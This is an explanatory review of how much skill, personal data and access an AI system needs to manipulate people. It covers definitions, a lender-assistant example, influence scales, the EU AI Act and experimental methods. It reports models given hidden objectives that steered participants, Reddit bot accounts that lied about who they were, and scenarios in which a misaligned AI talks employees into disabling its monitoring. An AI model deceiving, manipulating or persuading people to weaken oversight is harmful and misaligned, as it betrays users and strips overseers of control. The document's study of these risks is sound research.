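# How much personal data and access an AI system needs to manipulate a person

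## What manipulation is and what a persuader needs

AI manipulation is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what a person believes or does by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or otherwise bypassing their judgement. These systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore hold a conversation. A fraudster may instruct a model to manipulate, but manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues pointed out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). The text that a model learns from contains many examples of people manipulating each other, and training that rewards a model for getting people's approval or clicks also rewards manipulative ways of getting them.

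Governments and AI companies now study AI manipulation with experiments on people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on dozens of such studies with more than 80,000 participants. Much of the argument over how dangerous AI influence could become is about how much skill, knowledge of the person, and access to their time and surroundings a system would need. The answer depends partly on what counts as manipulation, and philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition.

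### Forms of influence

Suppose someone needs £10,000 to replace a car and asks the assistant on a lender's website which loan to take. The lender offers a three-year loan and a five-year loan, both at 8 per cent a year. The three-year loan would cost about £313 a month, with about £1,280 in total interest. The five-year loan would cost about £203 a month, but the total interest would be about £2,165. The lender earns more on the five-year loan and has set up the assistant to sell it. In this example, the assistant is the persuader and the borrower is the target.

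Influence is the broadest term and covers anything the assistant does that changes the borrower's mind or choice. Rational persuasion is influence by reasons. For example, the assistant could set out both monthly payments and both totals, and argue that the smaller payment leaves room for a bad month. The borrower can check the sums and disagree. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

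Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, for instance that the two loans cost the same in the end. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because a person can manipulate without planting any falsehood. Suppose the borrower mentions that two other lenders have turned them down, and the assistant keeps bringing up the refusals until signing today feels like a way to avoid a third. This impairs the borrower's judgement even though every statement is true.

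Coercion removes a person's options without interfering with their judgement. Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, define it as leaving the target only one acceptable choice. If the borrower already owed the lender money and the assistant threatened court action unless they signed, the borrower would fully understand their position and sign because of it.

Authors define "persuasion" differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances, such as charging triple the rate to a borrower with nowhere else to go) and persuasion, which the target could at least in theory resist. Persuasion here includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Simon uses the word more narrowly and contrasts it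 with manipulation. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) uses it broadly, including lying, emotional pressure and selectively true facts, and excluding only crude threats and crude bribes. So a headline that AI is "persuasive" may mean that it argues well, or merely that people changed their answers after talking to it.

### What makes influence manipulative

In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) summarizes this as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The account handles true but selective arguments well. The assistant stresses that the five-year loan cuts the monthly payment by £110 but leaves out that it costs about £885 more overall, and the borrower takes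 this for impartial help. If the assistant had announced that its job was to sell longer loans, the borrower would probably have asked what it was leaving out. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with language models, similarly separates a system's stated intent, such as helping, from a hidden one, such as selling a more expensive product.

Openly declared emotional appeals are harder to explain on the view that manipulation must be hidden. The assistant might announce its purpose and then ask the borrower to picture the children waiting for a bus in January because the old car has died. Nothing is hidden, yet people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, and all of these are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither the intention nor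 the influence. Defenders can also argue that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has either faced pressure they could not resist, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason, which people are free to do. That keeps the definition but excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

Other accounts define manipulation by how it affects the target's reasoning. One is that manipulation bypasses reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is too narrow if taken literally, because it would include subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but hardly any everyday tactics. The borrower who hears the selective argument, for example, reasons correctly from half the facts. Extending the account to every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it would then include graphic warnings on cigarette packets and dressing smartly for an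 interview. Massimo Renzo offers a better version, in which the manipulator uses the target's ability to reason to stop them responding properly to the reasons they have, as happens with the selective argument.

It also allows a finer judgment of the emotional appeal, especially when combined with Robert Noggle's idea that an emotion is faulty when it does not suit the situation. If the old car really is about to fail and the family depends on it, some worry is appropriate, and an appeal to that worry directs the borrower to something that matters. If the car is sound, the same words produce a fear that the facts do not support. Whose reasons count is still unsettled. A borrower whose one aim is to get through the winter has good reason to want the low payment, whatever a financial adviser would think of the total.

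Definitions written for people lean on what the manipulator meant, which is awkward when the manipulator is a program. Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed four marks by which to describe manipulation by an AI system, without requiring that all of them be present:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. An assistant whose training rewards signed loans has an incentive to influence borrowers.
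- **Intent.** The system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. No claim about consciousness is involved. One possible test is to see whether the assistant changes its approach when the old one stops producing signatures.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** On one definition that they discuss, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

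Each mark has its own weakness, and the loan shows most of them. An incentive may exist without the system acting on it. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but without it an accidental piece of bad advice looks the same as a systematic pattern. Asking borrowers whether they noticed any influence may prompt them to say yes. Whether the £885 counts as harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, since a borrower who could not have kept up payments of £313 a month might have defaulted on the cheaper loan.

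The four marks work well for the selective argument. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone is kept off a plane by being told about recent crashes that really happened. The marks fit the declared emotional appeal less well. Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while one who knows and does not agree has been coerced. A parent who resents a guilt trip, could refuse, and gives in anyway does not obviously belong in either group. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same framework to European law, also accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

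El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish persuasion from manipulation by mechanism, the psychological route by which an output works. This is the most practical approach for anyone who has to test a system. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Their list of mechanisms includes flattery, false authority, fearmongering and cherry-picking, which describes the selective loan argument. They concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same conversation.

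The approach also separates harm to the decision process from harm caused by the outcome. If the assistant frightens the borrower into taking a loan, it damages their decision process even if the loan happens to suit them. A borrower persuaded by honest argument can weigh everything, sign, and still be harmed by the loan after losing their job. A measure based only on outcomes will confuse these cases.

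### Why most experiments measure persuasion

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from how the researchers treated them. In studies of AI persuasion, researchers usually have one group talk to an AI system, then compare that group's beliefs or choices with those of a group that did not. This shows how much people's beliefs or choices changed, but not whether a good reason, a half-truth or a frightening picture changed them.

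Some evaluations don't distinguish manipulation from persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that rule, the assistant that honestly lays out both loans would count as a manipulator whenever its advice changed someone's mind. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model had a covert goal in each conversation. In one condition the researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics; in another they told it not to deceive. They counted the manipulative cues in its messages and separately measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They called the second measure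 "persuasive efficacy" because people might have responded to honest content as well as manipulative content. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so neither measure is a good guide to the other.

Researchers may not ethically talk participants into real harm, which limits the evidence further. The experiment closest to the loan case used imaginary purchases and personal dilemmas. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult a neutral assistant, one with a hidden objective, or one with a hidden objective and psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included products that were excessive or made the buyer dependent. People switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with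 28 or 36 per cent with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). The added tactics made almost no difference, and most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

This is good evidence that a hidden objective can steer advice, at least when no money is at stake. The experiment can't show how much hiding the objective contributed, because it had no comparison assistant that openly pushed the same bad product.

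*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compares covert and open persuasion by chatbots. Of 3,160 participants, some spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. Concealment therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger effect. But the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open one had the person's attention from the start, so the gap may be due as much to opportunity as to secrecy.

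### Capability, information and access

A persuader can draw on three things: capability, information, and access. Capability is its skill at influencing people in general, which includes finding arguments, choosing words, reading replies, and planning several steps ahead. Developers can raise it by building a stronger model or through post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Information is what the persuader knows about this target, whether from a profile it had beforehand or from the conversation. Access is the persuader's reach into the target's life, including time, channels of contact, an existing relationship, and control over what the target sees or can do.

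Honest persuaders and manipulators can both use personal information. An honest adviser, for example, needs to know a borrower's income. El-Sayed and colleagues find little harm in personalisation itself, but warn that it can make manipulation more effective, such as when fearmongering is aimed at a person prone to anxiety. Access can also serve honest ends, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a long series of exchanges allows influence in steps too small to notice. A system also cannot gain access just by being clever. Simon calls getting hold of someone's attention the difficult part, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, observes that AIs can out-debate people but cannot make them listen.

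One input can partly substitute for another. A capable assistant with no information about the borrower can ask two friendly questions and learn about the refusals from other lenders, or use an argument that appeals to nearly everyone, such as a lower monthly payment. A crude program doesn't need eloquence if it has data showing that the rent is due on Friday and the account is empty. It can send a one-line offer on Thursday evening.

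Access can make both arguments and a personal profile unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in every 100 visitors to a lender's website opens a chat with the assistant, and that the chat wins over 20 in every 100 who do. The chat then changes the choices of 2 visitors in 1,000. Now suppose that the lender ticks the five-year option in advance on the application form, and that 5 in every 100 visitors leave it ticked when they would otherwise have chosen three years. That changes 50 choices in 1,000 without any argument or profile. If the form offers only the five-year loan and the borrower has nowhere else to go, the lender doesn't need to persuade anybody. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, which could exert coercive power over a dependent user by hiding results.

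This substitution has limits, because skill and information have no effect if the person never sees the message. One input can also increase another. An assistant that has managed the borrower's budget for six months will have learned most of what a profile could contain, and may have earned their trust. Researchers can separate the inputs by limiting access to a single conversation and varying the model or the profile. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes work of this sort, with 19 models and over 76,000 participants. This design can isolate the effects of capability and supplied information, but it doesn't measure what six months of access would add.

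## From trivial to arbitrary influence

The capability, information and access a persuader needs depend on what it is trying to achieve. Trivial influence is a small change in a belief or choice that the target holds loosely or already leans towards. For example, a lender's assistant may tip an undecided borrower towards the longer loan with one well-chosen sentence. Arbitrary influence is the power to reliably make anyone believe or do whatever the persuader chooses. An assistant with that power could get any customer to sign over their house.

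Most of the influence that people worry about lies between these extremes, and it varies on at least six dimensions: distance from what the target already wants, stakes, reliability, duration, precision, and whether the persuader may choose its target. A system that talks a few people into something drastic is therefore not simply more or less manipulative than one that influences millions of people slightly.

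### What makes influence stronger

Distance is how far the belief or act lies from what the target already wants. Someone shopping for a car may need only a nudge to pick one model over another, but someone who gave up driving ten years ago is much harder to sell to. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that most real persuasion works by keeping this distance short. The easiest way to persuade people is to offer them something that is in their interests, because then the persuader only has to show them true evidence.

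Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became a powerful leader of the Democrats in the US Senate although many senators disliked and distrusted him. Senators often sat on committees they had not wanted, so Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, arranged swaps, and gained influence over the senators who benefited. Someone who saw only the votes that followed might have thought Johnson had an almost hypnotic gift, but he had changed what senators could get without changing what they wanted.

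Stakes are what the target or somebody else could lose. They often, but not always, rise with distance. Buying a house is a high-stakes decision even for a couple who have wanted that house for years, and ordering a coffee is a low-stakes one even for a lifelong tea drinker. Low-stakes experiments are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. Linch (2026) makes this point in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, about a study in which AI systems raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. The donations were fractions of a pound, and a person who gives away 40 pence after a pleasant chat may not give away £4,000.

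Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, and an average can hide it. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and a chatbot raises the average by 5 points. Everyone may have moved by 5 points, or 1 person in 20 may have swung from total opposition to total support while the other 19 did not change. The difference would matter a great deal to someone looking for a handful of converts.

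Duration is how long the change has to last. A fraudster needs the victim to believe a story only until the bank transfer clears, while a sect needs its members to keep deciding to stay for years. Precision is how exactly the persuader controls what the person does. Frightening someone about their savings is imprecise, since they might ring the bank, ask their son, or do nothing. Getting them to send £4,000 to a particular account before five o'clock is precise.

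### Any target or one named target

Persuading a particular person is far harder than persuading whoever happens to respond.

Suppose a message persuades 1 in every 1,000 people to do something they would otherwise refuse to do. If it is sent to a million people, it will persuade about 1,000. A sender who needs only one success can message far fewer people, because the chance of at least one success among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 people. But if the sender needs to persuade a specific person, such as the engineer who holds a particular password, the same message has a 99.9 per cent chance of failing.

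Trying the engineer repeatedly might not help. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the rate may instead reflect differences between people. Perhaps 1 person in 1,000 would agree at once, and the other 999 would refuse however often anyone asked. In that case, the engineer is almost certainly one of the 999, and sending more messages would not help. The results of a campaign that contacts each person once are consistent with either explanation, so they are very little evidence of what persistence would achieve with one individual.

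A named group can be easier or harder to influence than a named individual. If any one of ten guards can open a door, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one will is 65 per cent. If all five members of a board must agree, a system that persuades each member 90 per cent of the time will still fail to get the board's agreement about four times in ten. Both figures hold only if people decide independently. In reality, a board may follow its chair, and a guard who becomes suspicious may warn the others.

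Different harms therefore require different kinds of influence. A fraudster can profit even if nearly all attempts fail, because anyone with savings will do, but each victim must take a specific action. A terrorist recruiter can also tolerate a high failure rate, but each recruit must change a great deal and stay changed. Swinging a close election requires a small change in many people, most of them undecided, who live where their votes could affect the result and who still hold the new opinion on polling day.

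Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control can involve both chosen and named targets. Tadepalli describes the worry that a system that can't yet act in the world by itself might convince humans to act for it. Almost any willing person could rent a server or open a bank account for it, but only a few employees may be able to switch off the monitoring at the company that built it, and the system can't replace them with more gullible people.

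An AI system may not have to overcome any resistance to gain power over a particular person. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will be in people's interest to trust what a powerful AI system says, and that they are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. The main question is then whether they notice that something is off and look into it. For example, a minister might have had two years of excellent advice from such a system. One bad recommendation among hundreds of good ones could do great damage, and the minister would see nothing in it that conflicts with what they already want.

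### Two scales of persuasive power

Two attempts to rank persuasive power appeared in 2026. One is a scale from an online forum where people discuss risks from AI. It has five levels, the fourth of which comes in two versions:

- **Level 1, subhuman.** The system persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman, although it may be very good at convincing people of a well-supported idea that it is explaining.
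- **Level 2, ordinary human.** It does about as well as somebody in the target's life who really wants something, or the best car salesman at the local dealership.
- **Level 3, charismatic leader.** It matches the most persuasive people in history, and can give someone completely different goals, such as devoting their life to a cause.
- **Level 4a, many charismatic leaders at once.** It has the same power over each person, but tailors its approach to very large numbers of people and steers them all towards one goal.
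- **Level 4b, truly hypnotic.** It gets people to do some things that they would never normally do, though not anything at all, by means that seem incomprehensible or spooky.
- **Level 5, arbitrary behavioural control.** It can make someone do anything their body is capable of. It might play a noise, for example, and the listener's arm would move one inch to the left.

The scale's author would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible.

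Each step up the levels changes something different. Going from a car salesman to a charismatic leader increases distance and duration. Level 4a increases the number of people influenced, but not necessarily the power over each of them. Level 4b increases distance again, and level 5 adds complete precision. A system could therefore influence millions of people, as in level 4a, without being able to influence anyone who wasn't already receptive.

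Even "charismatic leader" covers more than one kind of power. Rasputin had great influence over two people, the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, who believed he could heal their sick son. He had little or no influence over the men who murdered him. The founder of a mass movement may have millions of followers and still be unable to win over a particular neighbour.

The other ranking comes from Linch, who compares AI systems with people doing the same job. The tiers are the median human, the median professional (such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating), the peak human, and the superhuman. Examples of peak humans are Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. A superhuman system must be meaningfully better than such people on several important dimensions. This scale ranks the persuader's skill but does not measure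 what that skill could make a given target do.

In October 2026, Linch placed AI systems between the median human and the median professional overall, giving more weight to their modest effects on the world than to their strong results in experiments. By December, Linch had split the estimate, placing mid-2026 systems between the professional and the peak human in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the professional in real-world settings, which include long relationships and building movements.

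The two scales differ on where "superhuman" begins. The forum scale associates "recognisably superhuman" persuasion of an individual with the hypnotic levels, where the effect is much stronger than anything the most persuasive humans achieve. Linch says explicitly that superhuman persuasion requires neither hypnosis nor "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack a person's thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program. A system that was clearly better than Clinton at politics and Zhou at diplomacy, using recognisable methods, would be superhuman for Linch but might still count as a charismatic leader on the forum scale.

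Other authors use "superhuman" differently. Tadepalli calls frontier AI systems superhuman "on paper" because, in text conversations, they changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. For Binder, a system could be superhuman without being especially good at changing minds, if it tracked what thousands of people want and arranged better trades among them than any human broker could.

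These differences affect whether a prediction has come true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. AI systems can already do this if it means beating expert humans in a short experiment. They can't yet do it by Linch's standard, and hypnotic power would be a much larger step.

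### Five hard cases

The dimensions are more useful than either scale for judging a particular act, because acts that sound equally impressive may need quite different powers. The table gives rough judgements for five cases.

| Case | Distance from what the target wants | Stakes | How long the influence must last | Precision | Target and success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed survey answer | Small if the opinion is loosely held | Almost none | Minutes | Low | Anyone; a small average shift counts |
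| Signed petition | Small to moderate | Usually low | Minutes | High, but the act is easy | Anyone; a low rate is enough |
| Large money transfer | Large, unless the target misunderstands the situation | High | Minutes to days | High | Anyone with savings at a low rate, or one named employee at a high rate |
| Joining a movement | Varies greatly between people | Can become high | Months or years | Low | Anyone receptive; a low rate is enough |
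| Knowingly harming a relative | Extreme for nearly everyone | Extreme, perhaps irreversible | Possibly only minutes, at the decisive moment | High | A low rate would harm some families; a high rate with named people would approach arbitrary influence |

Changing a person's survey answer is close to the definition of trivial influence, at least when the person had no firm view before, but it can be a bigger achievement if they have held the opposite opinion for thirty years. Signing a petition is an act, so it is harder to dismiss as politeness towards the researcher, but it takes a few seconds and some people will sign just to end the conversation.

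Getting someone to transfer a large sum of money looks much more impressive, but it may not be. Suppose a father hears what sounds like his daughter's voice, asking for £8,000 to get out of a foreign jail. He already wants to help his daughter, so the caller only has to change one of his beliefs about the facts, and none of his values. Persuading him to send the same amount to someone he knows is a stranger, for no reason he finds good, would take far more power.

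Recruiting someone into a movement depends above all on how long the influence lasts. A member can leave in any week, so the persuader must keep succeeding or hand the new member over to a group whose friendship and routines will keep them from leaving. The influence needs little precision, and the recruiter may not know which of the movement's activities a new member will take up.

Cases in which a person harms a relative also differ in what that person believes. A mother who withholds her son's medicine because a chatbot has convinced her that it is poison does him serious harm while trying to protect him. A system could cause this kind of harm by convincing only a few parents in a very large population of something false. But a system that could get any loving parent, picked by name, to hurt their child knowingly would have something close to arbitrary influence.

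### The line in European law

The European Union has tried to define in law where influence stops being trivial. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some practices, including certain kinds of manipulation. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, but according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* it rolled back nothing already in force.

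The main ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of "materially distorting" someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
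4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The fine for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

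The *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these phrases. The guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). They define material distortion as a substantial impact on behaviour "rather than a minor influence". How the influence works also matters. The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, even when an honest argument leads someone to a decision they would never otherwise have made.

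The test does not require a system to influence people very reliably. One of the European Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise to excess, without rest or water. If the provider has not taken proper precautions, the chatbot meets the test as long as certain users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, even if nobody intended this.

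Under the guidelines, when a system affects a group, authorities should normally consider its likely effect on an average member. If the manipulation is so personalised that an average tells them little, they may consider what it can do to a specific individual. The European Commission modelled the average-person test on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law from 2005. The Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (November 2026) would repeal that directive, so the comparison may need updating.

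Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. A bruise would not normally count, but a serious injury would. By these standards, the ban would not cover a changed survey answer or most petition signatures. The European Commission gives a scam in a relative's cloned voice as an example of a deceptive technique. The ban could cover persuading someone to join a movement, depending on the movement. A chatbot that pushes people towards violent extremism may break the law, but one that recruits for a choir does not. Inciting someone to harm another person meets the threshold for significant harm.

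The loan from the lender's website is a borderline case. According to the guidelines, accurate information can still mislead, so leaving out the total cost might count as deceptive. An extra £885 over five years is probably not significant harm for a borrower with a steady income. The argument for harm is stronger for someone already deep in debt, whose situation might also bring the case under Article 5(1)(b).

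The threshold is harder to apply when influence is slight but widespread. The European Commission considers the number of people affected relevant and wants authorities to consider indirect and systemic harms. But it also says the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case. A chatbot that nudged a million voters slightly might decide an election without clearly meeting that standard. A dealmaker of the kind Binder describes could stay outside the ban if it was open about its aims and told everyone the truth. Each person would gain from their own deal, even if all the deals together gave the system more power than any of these people wanted.

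## How persuasive and manipulative power is measured

Most evidence on AI influence comes from experiments in which people give an opinion, talk to a chatbot, and give their opinion again. AI companies also run cheaper tests without human participants, such as games between two models. The same system can look powerful on one test and weak on another because the tests measure different things.

### The standard experiment

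Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win people over to a charge on cars entering a city centre. They recruit 1,000 people through a website that pays members of the public to take part in studies, and then follow five steps:

1. Each person rates their support for the charge from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each person at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group talks to the chatbot for about ten minutes. The control group does something else, such as reading a text on another subject.
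4. Everyone rates the charge again.
5. The researchers compare how much the two groups changed.

Say average support rises from 42 to 51 in the treatment group, and from 42 to 44 in the control group. (These figures are invented.) The treatment effect is the difference between the two changes:

treatment effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁) = (51 − 42) − (44 − 42) = 7 points

*T* and *C* are the average ratings in the treatment and control groups, and 1 and 2 mark the first and second ratings. People often change their answer a little the second time, perhaps because they have thought about the question or seen the news. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed all 9 points to the chatbot.

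Researchers can't observe both the rating a person gives after talking with the chatbot and the rating the same person would have given without the conversation. Instead, they randomly assign some people to a control group and compare the two groups' average ratings. This estimates the average effect, more reliably when the groups are large, but not the effect on any one person. The comparison also fails if people drop out of the groups unevenly. If 50 people who hate being lectured close the chat window, and the researchers leave them out, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was.

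The result also depends on what the control group reads. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave theirs a neutral text. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards with one-sided arguments, so their results show the effect of a conversation with an AI system beyond that of reading such arguments.

In the health experiments, people chose between two fictional supplements, and the cards looked like reviews from a focus group. The cards worked unusually well. Of the people who initially leaned the other way, 46 per cent switched after reading them, compared with 55 per cent after talking to a chatbot instructed to manipulate. In the finance experiments, where people divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, the figures were 35 per cent for the cards and 65 per cent for the chatbot. The chatbot's advantage therefore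 looks smaller in health partly because the cards were more persuasive there. The chatbot was also worse at discussing health, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, possibly because of built-in safeguards on health topics.

Researchers often report such results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched after talking to the manipulative chatbot and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. After the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share of people who switched was 65 per cent after the chatbot and 35 per cent after the cards, so people were less than twice as likely to switch after the chatbot, not 3.44 times as likely.

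### Opinions, actions and follow-ups

The easiest outcome to collect is judged persuasiveness, where people read an argument and say how convincing it is. These judgements can be a poor guide to whether the argument changes anyone's mind. A supporter of the car charge may find an argument for it excellent without changing position at all, and an opponent may soften a little even after calling the same argument weak. Dalmiere and colleagues therefore ignored such judgements and measured how far people's own positions moved.

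A stated attitude is closer to what a persuader wants, but participants may guess the study's purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want. Actions that require some sacrifice are harder to fake. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to sign petitions, consult advisers, and give up or risk part of a small bonus. The table shows their counts as percentages.

| Domain | Outcome | After the cards | After the manipulative chatbot |
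|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 49% |
| Public policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 40% |
| Public policy | Donated part of the bonus | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched preferred fund | 35% | 65% |
| Finance | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 20% |
| Finance | Risked a bonus on their choice | 52% | 62% |
| Health | Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 55% |
| Health | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% |
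| Health | Gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 10% | 11% |

Opinions changed much more than actions did. Of the six actions, only signing the petition and risking the bonus showed a difference too large to attribute to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for switching opinions cover only people who started on the other side, while the figures for actions cover everyone. But it makes sense that actions would change less, since someone can decide the risky fund is the better investment and still prefer to keep the pound.

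Even these actions were partly make-believe, because the charities, funds and supplements did not exist. Participants thought they were real until the researchers told them the truth at the end.

Results also depend on the rule for counting a change. Akbulut and colleagues counted a switch when a rating crossed the midpoint of 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a much larger move from 5 to 45 did not.

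None of these measures shows whether the change lasts, so some researchers contact participants again weeks later. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, described by Linch, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the reduction was still there two months later. A follow-up also helps to rule out politeness, since people have little reason to keep feigning agreement long after the conversation. The two results can differ for other reasons, such as the person forgetting the arguments or hearing a friend rebut them.

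### Comparing AI with people

A treatment effect of 7 points is hard for most readers to interpret without a human baseline, which is the result that human persuaders get on the same task. In an average of earlier studies, AI systems were about as persuasive as people, but Tadepalli notes that the results varied greatly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI system held a conversation or wrote a single message.

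Human baselines also depend on which people the researchers choose and what they let them do. Paid volunteers with no stake in the argument are a weaker baseline than professional fundraisers. Typing speed also matters. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), elite debaters matched AI systems only after the researchers had coached the debaters and capped the length of the AI systems' messages. A text chat also removes much of what makes some people persuasive, such as a voice, a face, or a long friendship, so a baseline measured this way can't show how an AI system would compare with a close friend or relative.

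Another test uses the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had its models write replies to such posts, and contractors rated how persuasive the replies were. According to Linch, GPT-4o did better than about 78% of human replies. The contractors were judging arguments about other people's opinions, so the test doesn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

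Researchers from Zurich later tested GPT-4o on the forum itself, without telling its users. The model's accounts reached the 98th percentile for how often they changed real users' minds. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, the two results are about 1.3 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out scores are).

Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do. That may be right, but the two tests differed in several ways. The Zurich accounts passed as human, and some lied, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. People may not trust or pity a labelled chatbot as they would another person.

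A percentile also ranks persuaders without showing how often they change minds. If a typical reply on the forum changes the poster's mind 1 time in 100, and the best replies do so 5 times in 100, a system at the 98th percentile would still fail 95 times in 100. The people who reply are also self-selected, and many may have spent only two minutes on their answer.

### Games between models and simulated people

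Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so developers also test models on each other. In OpenAI's game MakeMeSay, one model, the attacker, tries to get another, the defender, to say a secret codeword. If the word is "umbrella", for example, the attacker might ask what to pack for a rainy trip. The attacker isn't allowed to say the word itself, and it loses if the defender guesses the codeword or gets through 15 turns without saying it.

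xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a document on the safety tests of one of the company's models, uses this game as its only test of manipulation. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games, and the older Grok 4 won 13 per cent. xAI concluded that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since it did badly at a particularly simple test.

That is weak evidence, because the game tests the narrow skill of steering a conversation towards one harmless word without arousing suspicion. A fraudster who fakes an emergency doesn't need that skill, because they tell the victim exactly what they want. The win rate also depends on the defending model. xAI used a version of Grok 3 Mini that does not reason before it answers, and the same attacker would win less often against a model that was better at detecting the attempt.

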